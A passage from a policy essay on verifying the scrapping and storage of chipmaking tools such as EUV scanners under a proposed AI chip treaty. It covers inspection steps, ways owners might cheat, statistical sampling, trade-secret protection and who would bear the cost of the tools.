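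The rule also gives power to whoever issues the certificates. In the draft, the United States and China can each veto the CTB's decisions, so either could block certificates for the other's scrapped scanners and then complain that the other was over its limit. A deadline would help, such as giving inspectors ten days either to sign or to name the part they doubt and explain why.

### The inspection, step by step

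Verification starts in the fab, while the scanner is still installed. Inspectors compare the serial numbers on the frame and critical parts with the baseline declaration and ASML's delivery and service records. A number plate alone proves little, because someone could easily unscrew it and attach it to another machine. During the baseline inspection, inspectors could therefore also take a close-up photograph of a small patch of each critical part, with scratches or machining marks that would be hard to copy. Comparing it with a second photograph taken before destruction would show whether the part is the same.

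Inspectors then confirm that the scanner is complete and genuine. The best proof is a demonstration in which the operator exposes a few test wafers and the inspectors check the pattern and the speed. A scanner that passes must contain a light source, good optics, stages and software.

The parties would have to agree on this test in advance, as the parties to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did for centrifuges. That deal's list of nuclear commitments, *Annex I* (EEAS), called for a standard template for describing each type of centrifuge and an agreed procedure for measuring the performance of three types. Some surplus scanners will be broken or already in crates, and inspectors would have to open those and check each part.

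After the test, the owner's staff disconnect and decontaminate the scanner, which may take weeks. The critical parts should stay under seal or in an inspector's sight until the crew destroys them. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors be allowed to watch chips being moved, and that the sender and receiver of an international transfer coordinate the route, custody and receipt with the CTB. The same procedure would work for crates of scanner parts. It would be simpler to destroy the mirrors before they leave the site. This could be done in a closed workshop next to the cleanroom, but not in the cleanroom itself, where glass dust could ruin the wafers in neighboring machines.

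Under the CFE Treaty, inspectors often recorded the weapons' serial numbers, left, and came back to check the wreckage. Inspectors of scanners should stay and watch the crew break every critical part, because a crushed mirror from a retired machine looks much like one from a working machine. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires inspectors from both the United States and China to approve medium-sized AI training runs in person. Inspectors from both countries could also witness the destruction of scanners, since each government would probably trust its own inspector most. One inspector would read out each part's number before the crew broke it, and a camera would record both steps.

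The inspectors also weigh each part before the crew breaks it and weigh the fragments afterwards. Suppose a mirror weighed 40 kilograms and its fragments weigh 31. The owner would have to explain the missing nine. Grinding always loses some dust, so the parties would need to agree on a small tolerance. An owner could replace missing fragments with ordinary glass of the same weight, so a laboratory should test a few fragments for the right glass and coating. Inspectors then list everything the owner keeps. For chips, the draft forbids owners to salvage or resell any component unless the CTB expressly authorizes it.

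The inspectors and the owner sign the certificate only when all the parts are accounted for. Scher and colleagues leave its contents to an unwritten annex. For a scanner, it should give at least:

- the baseline entry, with the model and configuration
- the serial number and photograph of each critical part
- the damage to each part, the method and the weight of the fragments
- any part that was missing or did not match the toolmaker's records
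- the parts the owner kept and their destination
- the date, the signatures and the location of the debris

If a number doesn't match, the inspectors withhold the certificate for that machine until someone explains the discrepancy. They should probably raise it in private first, since the cause may be only a mistyped serial number. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) draw the lesson that disputes should be raised privately first from the collapse of the INF Treaty, whose commission could not settle the two sides' accusations. They argue that governments find it much harder to back down once a dispute over compliance is public.

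Inspectors should return several times after signing. They check that the debris is still in its containers, that the scanner's old bay is empty or holds only declared machines, and that none of the destroyed parts' serial numbers has turned up elsewhere. They also need to get in before anyone can remove hidden equipment. Under the Iran deal, a dispute over access to an undeclared site could last 24 days: 14 for Iran and the inspectors to agree, seven for a joint commission to advise, and three for Iran to comply. That might be fast enough to find a 180-ton scanner, because removing one takes time and leaves traces, but it would be far too slow for mirrors, which a few people could load into a truck in an afternoon. The draft by Scher and colleagues suggests putting large chip clusters at sites that inspectors can reach within 12 hours from an international airport. Warehouses that hold scanner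 parts would need a similar rule.

### How an owner could cheat

The crudest fraud is to present a scanner housing with the optics and stages removed. Inspectors would discover this as soon as they opened the housing or asked for a test wafer. An owner is more likely to try it with machines that have been in storage for years and that nobody expects to run.

An owner could cheat more subtly by swapping modules, for example by replacing the mirrors in a good scanner with a set from a retired one before presenting the scanner. If the old mirrors still work, the scanner might pass the test, but the mirrors' serial numbers would not match ASML's records for that machine. Custody has to start immediately after the test, because the owner could otherwise swap the mirrors during decontamination.

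An owner could move the number plate from a good scanner to an undeclared, worn-out one and hide the good scanner. A performance test would probably expose the swap, since the worn-out scanner is likely to be slower or print less accurately than expected from the good scanner's service history.

These three frauds involve the machine in front of the inspectors, so a careful inspection can catch them. Hidden spares and undeclared tools are more dangerous because even a flawless inspection of the declared machines would miss them. The crew could destroy 24 genuine scanners, and the inspectors could sign 24 accurate certificates, while another scanner or three sets of optics sat in a warehouse. Inspectors would have to find the hidden equipment through toolmakers' records, visits to undeclared sites, intelligence or a whistleblower.

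### The spare tubes at Arak

Iran may have hidden spares of this kind under the 2015 deal. At Arak, it was building a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons. The deal required Iran to remove the reactor's calandria, the vessel that holds the fuel, and fill its openings with concrete. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (January 2016) confirmed that Iran had done both and that the vessel could no longer be used for nuclear purposes.

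Three years later, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, told Iranian television that the country had secretly bought replacements for some of the parts. According to the translated excerpts in MEMRI's *Iran's Nuclear Chief Salehi* (2019), the concrete went into tubes inside the calandria, each three or four meters long and two or three centimeters across, and Iran had bought the same number of similar tubes. Salehi said he had told only Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and that Iran hid the purchase from the negotiators because they would have wanted concrete in those tubes too. He described the purchase as building "new bridges that would enable us to go back faster if needed."

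Nobody outside Iran seems to have confirmed the story, and Salehi had a reason to exaggerate, because hardliners were accusing the government of having ruined the reactor by filling its core with concrete. Radio Farda's *Nuclear Chief Says Iran Hid Information About Heavy Water Reactor* first reported that Iran had cheated by not filling the core, then corrected this, because Iran had agreed only to block the pipes inside the vessel. It is unclear how much time the tubes would have saved. Iran would still have needed a vessel to put them in, and Salehi said it was building a new one for the redesigned reactor that the deal allowed. Israeli airstrikes damaged the Arak complex in June 2025, according to NTI's *Arak Nuclear Complex*, so the time saved may never be tested in practice.

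Even if Salehi told the truth, the IAEA's finding was correct, because it concerned the calandria, which was full of concrete. The paragraph on the calandria in the EEAS text of the annex does not mention spare tubes, so Iran may not have broken it by keeping them.

The negotiators were more careful with centrifuges. The same annex required Iran to give the IAEA an inventory of every rotor tube and bellows (a flexible joint in the rotor), including those inside existing machines. Inspectors could count and number them all, and keep them under surveillance for 20 years. Iran also had to declare the machines that made these parts and let the IAEA monitor those machines continuously. They included flow-forming machines like the ones UNSCOM condemned in Iraq.

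A chip treaty should treat scanner optics the way the Iran nuclear deal treated centrifuge rotor tubes. Inspectors would number every set of optics in the baseline inventory, including spares. Possessing an undeclared set would itself be a violation, so an employee who saw one could report it without having to work out what it was for. Inspectors would also need to monitor the machines that polish and coat the mirrors, or a state that makes its own optics could restock after the inventory.

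Spare parts are a greater concern here than at Arak because a few could support a lot of production. If an owner could build three working scanners around three hidden sets of optics, they could expose about 177,000 wafers a year at the rates in the earlier example, almost three-quarters of the permitted output.

### Monitoring stored and disabled tools

A destroyed scanner needs occasional visits, but a stored or disabled one needs monitoring for as long as the treaty lasts. Nuclear inspectors have long experience of this. Mayhew and colleagues note that the standard agreements under which countries accept IAEA inspections have provided for seals and cameras since the early 1970s. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals around the world.

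The Iran deal combined several methods. Iran moved its excess centrifuges into a hall at its Natanz enrichment plant, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. The deal allowed electronic seals that report their condition to inspectors at the site, and inspectors could visit the relevant buildings daily on request. Iran also had to disable one group of centrifuges in place. It removed the rotors, the controls, and the electrical systems for vacuum, power and cooling, and injected epoxy resin into the pipes. In January 2016, the IAEA confirmed that these centrifuges were inoperable.

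A scanner needs similar services. Workers could cut off its electricity, cooling water and gas supplies and cap the pipes, and inspectors could seal the caps. EUV scanners use so much power that an owner could hardly run one unnoticed on a metered supply. But disconnecting the utilities does nothing to stop an owner from removing the optics and using them in another building. Every method has gaps like this:

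| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seal | Someone has opened a panel or crate | Anything until an inspector looks at it, entry through an unsealed panel, or a good forgery |
| Electronic seal | The same, almost at once | Tampering during a power or network failure, which the owner may have caused |
| Camera | People and crates entering or leaving | Work outside its view, or the contents of a closed crate |
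| Disconnected utilities and meters | An attempt to run the tool in place | Removal of parts, or use of a temporary power supply |
| Repeat visits | Missing parts, broken seals and new pipes | Anything the owner did and reversed between visits, and anything at another site |

Seals, cameras and inspections are much stronger together. To remove a scanner's mirrors unnoticed, an owner would have to defeat the seal on the housing, avoid the camera and leave something inside that would satisfy the next inspector. Maintenance gives the owner the best excuse, because someone has to open the housing to care for the stored optics. Inspectors should therefore attend all maintenance, check the part numbers and apply new seals themselves.

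The interval between visits should be much shorter than the time it takes to get a tool running. If a stored scanner takes three months to install and no cameras or electronic seals monitor it, an owner inspected every six months could install it and run it for up to three months before inspectors noticed. With monthly visits, inspectors would find the work at least two months before the first exposure. A large warehouse might justify permanent inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in private industry, where the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

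Owners may also have legitimate reasons to take tools out of storage. Iran could replace failed centrifuges one for one with stored ones of the same type, after the IAEA had confirmed that the old machine had failed or was damaged. Without that check, Iran could have called a working centrifuge broken and ended up with two. In spring 2016, the IAEA (2016) reported that Iran had not yet taken any of its basic IR-1 centrifuges out of storage as replacements at the main plant. A chip treaty would need the same check before an owner unsealed a spare scanner, and the failed machine would then have to be stored or destroyed.

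All of this depends on the host government's continued consent. Iran began to drop its commitments step by step in May 2019 and stopped carrying them out altogether in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In June 2022, it ordered the removal of all the cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the deal. As a result, the agency permanently lost what it calls continuity of knowledge for centrifuges, rotors and bellows, meaning the unbroken record that connects an earlier count with what exists now. In February 2026, the agency was still warning of lost continuity of knowledge in Iran, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

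Monitoring can also lapse for lack of money. The IAEA put the cost of its work under the deal and a related inspection agreement at €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from outside its regular budget. As of late August 2025, pledges covered the work only until the end of January 2026. A chip treaty should secure the money for monitoring before any owner puts a scanner into storage.

After a gap in monitoring, inspectors of chipmaking tools would in some respects have an easier job than the IAEA did. They could look for 24 very large scanners with numbered mirrors and ask ASML which ones had come back into service. They would have much more trouble tracing several hundred interchangeable etcher chambers.

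### Examining every scanner but only some etchers

Checking serial numbers is quick, so inspectors can do it for every tool. A full examination, in which they open the machine, test it and check each critical part, takes much longer. If there are many etchers, inspectors could fully examine a random sample, though the crew would still destroy all of them.

Suppose an owner presents N etchers and r of them are shams, such as empty shells or machines with worn-out chambers. If inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance that they miss every sham is

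P(miss) = C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bottom of the fraction counts all the samples the inspectors could draw, and the top counts those that contain only genuine machines.

With 100 etchers, five shams and a sample of 20, the inspectors leave 80 machines unexamined, and they miss the fraud only if all five shams are among those 80. The chance of that is

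(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.32

They therefore have a 68 percent chance of finding at least one sham. A sample of 45 raises it to 95 percent.

| Shams among 100 etchers | Chance of finding at least one with 20 examined | With 45 examined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 percent | 45 percent |
| 5 | 68 percent | 95 percent |
| 10 | 90 percent | Over 99 percent |

Sampling usually catches large frauds but is likely to miss a single fake. That is acceptable for ordinary etchers, because one machine adds little capacity. With the invented figures from the earlier count, an etcher with four chambers can process about 3,500 wafers, or 1.5 percent of the 240,000 that the treaty permits. Five hidden etchers would add about 7 percent, and the owner would still need scanners to use them.

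By the same calculation, sampling works poorly for scanners. One EUV scanner can expose about 59,000 wafers a year, a quarter of the permitted output. If one of the 24 surplus scanners were a sham and inspectors examined 12, they would miss it half the time. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it, they would have to examine 23, so they may as well examine all 24. The extra work is small compared with the value of the machines. Inspectors should also examine every etcher of the rare types, such as the best ones for cutting deep, narrow holes.

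The formula assumes that the owner cannot predict which machines inspectors will choose. Inspectors should therefore draw the sample only after the owner has presented all 100. If the owner presented the etchers in batches and knew that inspectors had done all their examinations on the early ones, it could leave the shams until last. Inspectors should also open every chamber of the machines they choose, since an owner might replace only one chamber in each.

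The formula also assumes that an examination always exposes a sham. If inspectors recognize only 80 percent of the shams they examine, the chance of catching at least one of five with a sample of 45 falls from 95 to 90 percent. Better examinations may therefore be worth more than a larger sample. If inspectors find one sham, the owner should have to let them examine every remaining machine and pay for the work, so that a cheat caught with one sham risks having all of them discovered.

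### Protecting trade secrets

Scanners contain some of the most valuable trade secrets in manufacturing, and the inspectors might come from a country that is trying to copy them. ASML and its suppliers want to protect the design of the mirrors, motors and light source. The chipmaker wants to hide its recipes, yields and fab layout. It keeps some of this information from ASML too.

Diplomats have recognized this problem but haven't solved it in detail. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the Iran deal, refers to taking "every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets." The annex uses almost the same words about the IAEA's requests for access. Neither passage specifies what an inspector may photograph or who may keep the photographs. A chip treaty would need to settle this before the first inspection, because revealing a toolmaker's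 secrets can't be undone.

Some simple measures can protect the chipmaker's confidential information. The chipmaker can copy its recipes and wipe them from the scanner before inspectors arrive, since the inspectors have no reason to read them. The test wafers should carry a standard ASML pattern instead of a customer's design. Staff can cover neighboring machines and turn off screens. Inspectors should photograph only the agreed patches and numbers, using cameras that belong to the treaty organization and stay on site. Scher and colleagues propose comparable limits for inspectors of AI training, who could not take data or storage devices out of the building.

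Hiding parts to protect toolmakers' secrets also makes cheating easier. If a stage is shredded inside a closed box to hide its motors, the inspectors can't tell whether the motors are in the box. An inspector from a neutral country could look inside and tell the others only whether the parts match the declaration. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends neutral third-party verifiers and methods of sharing data without revealing all of it. It deals with tampering during chip design or manufacture, but toolmakers' secrecy causes much the same difficulty. It might be hard to find neutral inspectors who know enough about scanners and have never worked for ASML, its customers or its rivals.

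Serial numbers can be sensitive too, because a full list from ASML would show every government how many machines each chipmaker has and how old they are. ASML could instead give the inspectors a coded fingerprint of each entry when the treaty begins, calculated from the serial number, the machine's details and a long random number that ASML keeps secret. When a scanner came up for destruction, ASML would reveal its entry and random number, and inspectors would calculate the fingerprint again. If it matched, they would know that ASML had not altered the entry since the treaty began, but would learn nothing about the other scanners. Someone, perhaps a neutral auditor with access to ASML's accounts, would still have to check that the original list was complete.

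The debris creates a conflict between verification and secrecy. Other parties may want to examine the fragments after the first inspectors leave, so someone has to keep them. But the fragments could also help engineers copy the scanner, and the owner's government may be the most eager to study them. The treaty organization could hold the fragments in sealed containers and let visiting inspectors see them but not take samples. Once every party has had a chance to check, a crew could grind or melt the remains while inspectors watch. Melting them at that stage would not weaken verification, because the certificate, photographs and weights would already be on file.

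Inspectors will still remember what they saw. The treaty could bar them from working for a toolmaker or chipmaker for several years, but they would need to be paid enough to accept that. It could also let ASML object to particular inspectors, but not to everyone from one country. Destroying the optics early would also leave inspectors less to see during the weeks the crew spent taking the rest of the scanner apart.

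## What scrapping costs and who pays

Inspections cost little compared with the machines. The IAEA's work under the Iran deal cost €10.4 million a year, while a single new EUV scanner now costs more than 20 times as much. The value of the tools therefore makes up nearly all the cost of a scrapping program, and owners and governments would measure that value very differently.

### What chipmaking tools cost

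ASML doesn't publish a price list, but ASML (2025) gives the number of scanners of each type that it sold that year and the revenue from them. Dividing revenue by number gives an average price:

| Type of scanner | Sold in 2025 | Revenue | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-NA EUV | 4 | €1.16 billion | €289 million |
| Standard EUV | 44 | €10.45 billion | €237 million |
| Immersion DUV | 131 | €10.31 billion | €79 million |
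| Dry DUV, 193 nanometers | 16 | €0.43 billion | €27 million |
| Dry DUV, 248 nanometers | 78 | €1.00 billion | €13 million |

The averages mix new and refurbished machines and omit some of what owners spend. ASML's *Financial performance* reports that upgrades at customers' sites shifted a substantial part of EUV revenue from machine sales to service. The High-NA average is based on only four machines and looks low, since Tom's Hardware's *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (2026) cites industry reports that the machines cost more than €350 million each.

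EUV scanner prices have risen quickly. A standard model cost an average of €172 million in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML sold 17 EUV scanners for €4.1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, an average of €241 million (about $270 million) each. ASML charges more for faster machines, and older models that expose 160 to 170 wafers an hour sold for roughly €140 million to €170 million. It has also agreed on higher prices with its main customers, which will start to show in 2027 and take full effect from 2028.

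Etchers and deposition tools are harder to price because their makers don't usually publish unit sales alongside revenue. Each tool generally costs millions of euros rather than hundreds of millions, but a fab has far more of them. Chinese tools can cost 20 to 30 percent less than comparable foreign ones, according to Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights, quoted by WDEZ. A state that scrapped its ordinary foreign etchers might therefore replace them for less than it paid.

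### Four measures of the loss

The 24 surplus scanners in the earlier example expose 160 wafers an hour, so they are older models. If their owner paid €155 million for each four years ago, the loss from scrapping them could range from under €1 billion to more than €7 billion, depending on what the parties count.

Book value is the purchase price minus the depreciation the owner has already recorded. It is easy to audit, but it mostly reflects an accounting choice. Each scanner has €31 million left on the books if the owner writes off its machines evenly over five years, and €77.5 million if it does so over eight.

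Resale value, the price a buyer would pay today, is hard to establish for EUV scanners because so few are resold. ASML (2026) reports selling 27 used scanners of all types in 2025 and receiving €575.7 million in revenue from used machines. That is at most about €21 million each, compared with roughly €77 million for a new scanner. But most of the used machines were probably older and cheaper types, so the gap is weak evidence of how fast an EUV scanner loses value. The calculations below use an invented resale value of €90 million.

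Replacement cost is what the owner would have to spend to get the same capacity back. Buying 24 new scanners at €241 million each would cost €5.8 billion, about half of ASML's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But the current model exposes 230 wafers an hour, so 17 of them could do the work of the 24 old ones for €4.1 billion. An owner who claimed the cost of 24 new scanners would be asking others to pay for much more capacity than it lost.

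Lost output is the profit on the chips that the machine would have made. At the rates used earlier, a scanner exposes about 59,000 wafers a year. If each finished wafer earned a profit of €5,000, an invented figure, the scanner would account for €295 million a year, more than the price of a new one. This figure exaggerates the scanner's contribution, because the wafers also need etchers, deposition tools, engineers and a building. An owner that also claimed lost output for its etchers would be claiming the same profit twice.

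| Measure | Loss on 24 scanners |
|---|---|
| Book value, five-year write-off | €0.7 billion |
| Resale value | €2.2 billion |
| Replacing the capacity with 17 faster scanners | €4.1 billion |
| Replacing all 24 scanners one for one | €5.8 billion |
| Lost output | €7.1 billion a year |

A treaty should not count lost output as a cost of destruction, though owners would naturally claim it, because the limit on production causes that loss whether a scanner is destroyed or sealed in a warehouse. Replacement cost, which owners would claim if that failed, is also a poor basis for payment. Owners have no permitted use for new scanners while the treaty holds, and if a state breaks it, the cost of buying new ones is part of the penalty.

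Resale value is the closest measure of what the owner gives up, but the treaty will depress it. Once governments limit chip production everywhere, hardly anyone will want a used EUV scanner. The parties should therefore use the market price on a date before the negotiations began, ideally the date they use for the baseline. This would still underpay some owners, because a scanner working in a fab is worth more to its owner than a crated one is to a buyer who has to spend months installing it. A fixed supplement for installation would cover most of the difference.

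### The price of a month's delay

These figures allow an estimate of what the parties pay for a longer breakout time. In the earlier example, stored scanners returned to use after ten months on average. Replacements for destroyed scanners took 28.5 months if the first delivery came after one year and 40.5 months if it came after two, so destruction adds 18.5 or 30.5 months.

If the equipment is valued at its full replacement cost of €5.8 billion, each added month costs €190 million with the two-year wait and €313 million with the one-year wait. At resale value, those figures are €71 million and €117 million. The resale figures are better for judging whether destruction is worthwhile, because a state that complies with the treaty never buys the replacements.

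The average does not distinguish between early and late months. The other parties will care more about delaying the first few scanners if they can respond within a year, and more about delaying the last ones if they fear a long build-up. The calculation also assumes that scanners limit the state's output. Paying to scrap ordinary etchers might cause no delay if the state still had more etchers than it needed to process the wafers from its scanners.

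### When storage becomes the more expensive choice

Storage lets the owner keep the machine, but someone has to pay for a clean building, maintenance, seals, cameras and inspectors. The machine also loses value as ASML brings out faster ones. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML's next standard EUV model, due in early 2027, will expose 260 wafers an hour. That is over 60 percent more than the scanners in the example.

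Storing a machine for t years costs the same as destroying it at the start when

m × t = p × V × (1 − d)^t

Here m is the yearly cost of storage, V the machine's value today, d the share of its value lost each year, and p the chance that the owner will eventually be allowed to use or sell it. The left side is the storage bill, and the right side is the machine's expected remaining value. Once the bill exceeds that value, the owner would have saved money by scrapping the machine at once. The formula ignores interest and the cost of destroying the machine.

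The inputs in the table are invented. In the first row, storage costs €2 million a year, the machine is worth €90 million and loses 15 percent of its value each year, and the owner is certain to get it back.

| Assumptions | Years until the costs are equal |
|---|---|
| As described above | 9.5 |
| The machine loses 25 percent a year | 6.6 |
| Storage costs €5 million a year | 6.4 |
| The owner has only a one-in-four chance of getting it back | 5.0 |
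| The owner would otherwise have to replace the capacity, at €168 million | 12.0 |

The chance of getting a machine back matters as much as any measurable cost, and it depends on how long the parties expect the limits to last. Storage mostly postpones the loss and adds rent if they intend to keep the limits for decades, but destroying the machines would waste a lot of money if they plan to review the limits after three years. An owner will usually be more optimistic than a finance ministry about getting the machine back, so the parties could ask the owner to pay for storage. Companies that expected to use their machines again would pay, and the others would have a reason to ask for destruction.

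Storage would also cost more per machine as the stock shrank, because a guarded warehouse with 24 scanners needs about the same fence, cameras and inspectors as one with six. The parties could keep the cost down by using a few large sites, but this would increase the risk of seizure.

South Korean chipmakers have already stored some of their used tools in warehouses instead of selling them. Kaur, writing for Reuters, relayed a Financial Times report that Samsung and SK hynix had stopped selling used equipment for fear of violating American export controls on China and Western sanctions on Russia. Mobile World Live attributes the information to three traders in secondhand equipment, who dated the practice to 2022, and adds that some Chinese buyers had reportedly been reselling tools to Russia. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung and SK Hynix Halt Sales of Used Semiconductor Equipment* links that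 date to the first American restrictions on advanced chips and equipment for China.

The traders' account suggests that large companies will hold unused tools for years when selling them is politically risky. Storage isn't necessarily cheap, since the companies may have preferred paying for it to having a dispute with Washington. They also seem to have preferred storing the tools to scrapping them, perhaps because they hoped to sell them later. It would be sensible to start a buyout with old machines that have been stored for several years, because their owners have already managed without them.

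### How earlier disarmament programs paid

Germany had the second-largest obligation under the CFE Treaty, after Russia, because unification had left it with East Germany's weapons. *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997) puts the cost of Germany's reductions at more than 100 million Deutschmarks, or about €51 million at the fixed conversion rate. Ignoring inflation, that is around a fifth of the price of one new EUV scanner.

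Germany met a substantial part of its obligation by selling weapons to NATO allies or giving them away. Wallner argues that the high cost of approved destruction methods encouraged this, and that several Central and Eastern European countries exported weapons for the same reason. He calls the practice morally questionable at best, since it disarmed Europe by arming other regions. A chip treaty would create the same incentive if owners had to pay to destroy their equipment but could keep the money from selling it.

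Poorer countries struggled to pay even modest costs. Belarus stopped its reductions in February 1995, said it would rather sell its surplus tanks than pay to destroy them, and ignored a formal protest from NATO countries. It resumed in October, after the German foreign minister had promised support and the first technical aid had arrived, but that was too late to meet the November deadline. The other parties could probably have avoided this breach of the treaty by giving a few million more in aid at the start.

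Russia complained that destroying the tanks and armored vehicles the Soviet Union had moved beyond the Urals would cost about 30 million Deutschmarks. If that covered the roughly 5,500 vehicles still left, it came to only about 5,500 Deutschmarks each. In 1996, the other parties nevertheless agreed that Russia could, under certain conditions, leave vehicles outdoors with their hoods open until they decayed. They also agreed that the state of Russia's finances could justify substituting other measures if it failed to finish.

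Such a concession would be dangerous if applied to scanners. Rust ruins a tank's engine fairly visibly, but a scanner's mirrors, sealed in their housing, might survive for years in a neglected warehouse. The owner could also say that the machine was decaying while secretly maintaining the optics. If a state cannot afford proper destruction, it would be safer for others to pay for it.

The United States did so on a much larger scale in the former Soviet Union. From 1991, its Nunn-Lugar program helped to dismantle missiles, bombers and submarines in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. It mostly supplied equipment and contractors instead of paying governments for the weapons. The program is a good model for the work of destruction, but it hardly had to deal with compensation, because a bomber due for dismantling earned its owner nothing. Compensation is most of the cost of scrapping chipmaking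 equipment.

A 1993 agreement on Russian uranium was closer to a purchase. The United States paid Russia for reactor fuel made by diluting 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from weapons. Scrapping a scanner yields no comparable product to help pay for the work.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, dealt with commercial producers. Its Multilateral Fund, which richer countries pay into, helped developing countries such as China and India stop making CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The fund paid in installments as independent checks confirmed that production was falling. A chip fund could similarly pay part when an owner declared its machines, part when it handed them over, and the rest when inspectors signed the destruction certificates. The comparison is limited because CFC producers could switch to other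 refrigerants, while a chipmaker has no substitute for an EUV scanner.

### What owners could claim in court

The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, and courts usually award market value. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court confirmed that this protects movable property as well as land, which would clearly help the owner of a scanner. When valuing land, courts generally ignore price changes caused by the project the government wants it for. The same approach would support valuing a scanner at its price before the chip negotiations.

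Governments often restrict production without compensating the companies affected, and an owner that could still make phone processors would have a weak claim for its lost AI business. This gives governments a financial reason to limit chip production and leave the tools alone. A permanent seal would fall between scrapping and a production limit. The owner would keep title to the scanner, but if it could neither use nor sell it for ten years, a court might well decide that the government had taken it.

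The government might cite *United States v. Caltex* (1952). The US Army had blown up oil facilities in Manila during the Second World War to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the owners nothing. The case would probably not help much, because a scrapping program planned over several years of peace would be very different from a wartime retreat.

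Foreign owners, such as Samsung and SK hynix, which have factories in China, may have further claims. Many investment treaties require compensation at the market value just before an expropriation became publicly known, though some make exceptions for national security. The parties could agree on a single scale of payments for all owners, paid by the host government. Otherwise, an arbitration panel might award a foreign company more than a domestic one received from the fund, and domestic owners would demand the same.

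The law protects owners more reliably in some countries than in others. China's constitution also provides for compensation, but the state owns or finances much of the country's chip industry, so compensation from the government would largely move public money from one account to another. China might still ask an international fund to pay these companies at the same rate as private owners elsewhere, and that request would be difficult to refuse.

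### Buyouts, funds, sales and spare parts

The simplest remedy is a buyout, in which a government or fund buys the machines and has them destroyed. A buyout also gives owners a reason to declare every scanner. But if the buyer paid a flat €90 million per machine, owners would hand over their slowest ones. Paying by speed would fix this. At €562,500 for each wafer an hour, the old scanner would still bring €90 million, and one that exposed 230 wafers an hour would bring about €129 million. The buyer should accept only machines in the baseline declaration, or dealers would start collecting old scanners to sell.

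A charge on the AI chips that the treaty still permits could fund the buyout. In the example, the state is allowed to make 7.2 million chips a year, so raising €2.2 billion over five years would require a charge of about €60 a chip. Covering the full replacement cost of €5.8 billion would require €161. Either charge would be a small fraction of the price of the most advanced AI chips, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Limiting supply would also raise the price of the permitted chips, giving a windfall to the companies that kept their scanners. It seems fair for those companies to compensate the ones that lost theirs.

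The charge would work less well between countries. A state with a large surplus and a small permitted output would collect little and owe a lot. A common fund could even this out, but governments would have to agree on shares, and contributors would want to know why they should pay a rival's chipmakers. A reasonable answer is that they are paying for delay, and if a month of extra warning is worth €71 million to them, it doesn't matter much that the money goes to a rival's company.

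In a supervised sale, an owner would sell its surplus scanners to a fab elsewhere that could use them within its own limit. This preserves their value and could cost the public nothing, but it doesn't reduce the world's stock unless the buyer scraps an equally fast machine. The Korean companies' fear of illicit resale also suggests that used tools are hard to track. Few buyers would qualify for an EUV scanner. Supervised sales make more sense for old dry DUV machines, which a maker of simple chips could use without adding much to anyone's ability to make AI chips.

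Selling spare parts would recover only a little money, because the treaty would have to forbid the sale of the optics and other most valuable parts. Selling the pumps, cabinets and chillers would cover some of the demolition cost. A fund could deduct their value from the buyout price and let the owner dispose of them.

### Who would bear the loss

ASML reports its sales by the location of its customers' factories. The figures include servicing and upgrades and cover only one toolmaker, but they give a rough idea of where the machines are.

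| Location | ASML sales, 2023–2025 | Share of total | Share of equipment sales, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | €27.0 billion | 30 percent | 23 percent |
| South Korea | €21.5 billion | 24 percent | 31 percent |
| Taiwan | €20.8 billion | 23 percent | 32 percent |
| United States | €11.8 billion | 13 percent | 13 percent |

Taiwan would probably lose the most EUV capacity. TSMC has more EUV scanners than any other company, according to Tom's Hardware, and it plans to rely on standard EUV for years. Many of its AI chips go to American designers such as Nvidia, so a charge on chips would pass part of the loss to American customers. Without such a charge, Taiwanese shareholders would bear most of the loss, and their government might have no initial seat on the treaty's governing council, as in the 2025 draft.

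South Korea's risk comes from its memory makers. Memory makers accounted for 34 percent of ASML's machine sales in 2025 and 46 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung and SK hynix have been buying heavily to meet demand for AI memory, so they would own many new, expensive scanners if a treaty were signed now. If compensation were based on resale value, they would receive more per machine than owners of older ones, but they would have had less time to earn back what they paid.

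If the treaty forced Intel to scrap its High-NA scanners, the company would lose its most expensive machines before they had made many chips to sell. Intel has already exposed more than a million wafers on the scanners and plans to use them in production in 2028. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research would lose orders, and the companies that design AI chips would have less manufacturing capacity to buy.

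China's surplus would consist of DUV machines. 24 new DUV immersion scanners cost about €1.9 billion, a third of the price of 24 EUV scanners. But the market price would understate China's loss, because China may be unable to buy replacements at any price, so it would have a good case for more compensation. Compensating China in cash might be unwise, though, because it could spend the money on building replacements. Even without cash compensation, Chinese toolmakers would benefit if chipmakers replaced scrapped foreign etchers with domestic ones.

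The Netherlands owns few of the tools but would also lose money. ASML earned €8.2 billion from service and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its sales, and would lose this income on any scanner that was scrapped. At the end of that year, its net liability to customers was €18.9 billion, mainly for goods and services they had paid for but not yet received. If a treaty cancelled their orders, they would want their deposits back. ASML had also advanced €1.2 billion to its optics supplier, Zeiss.

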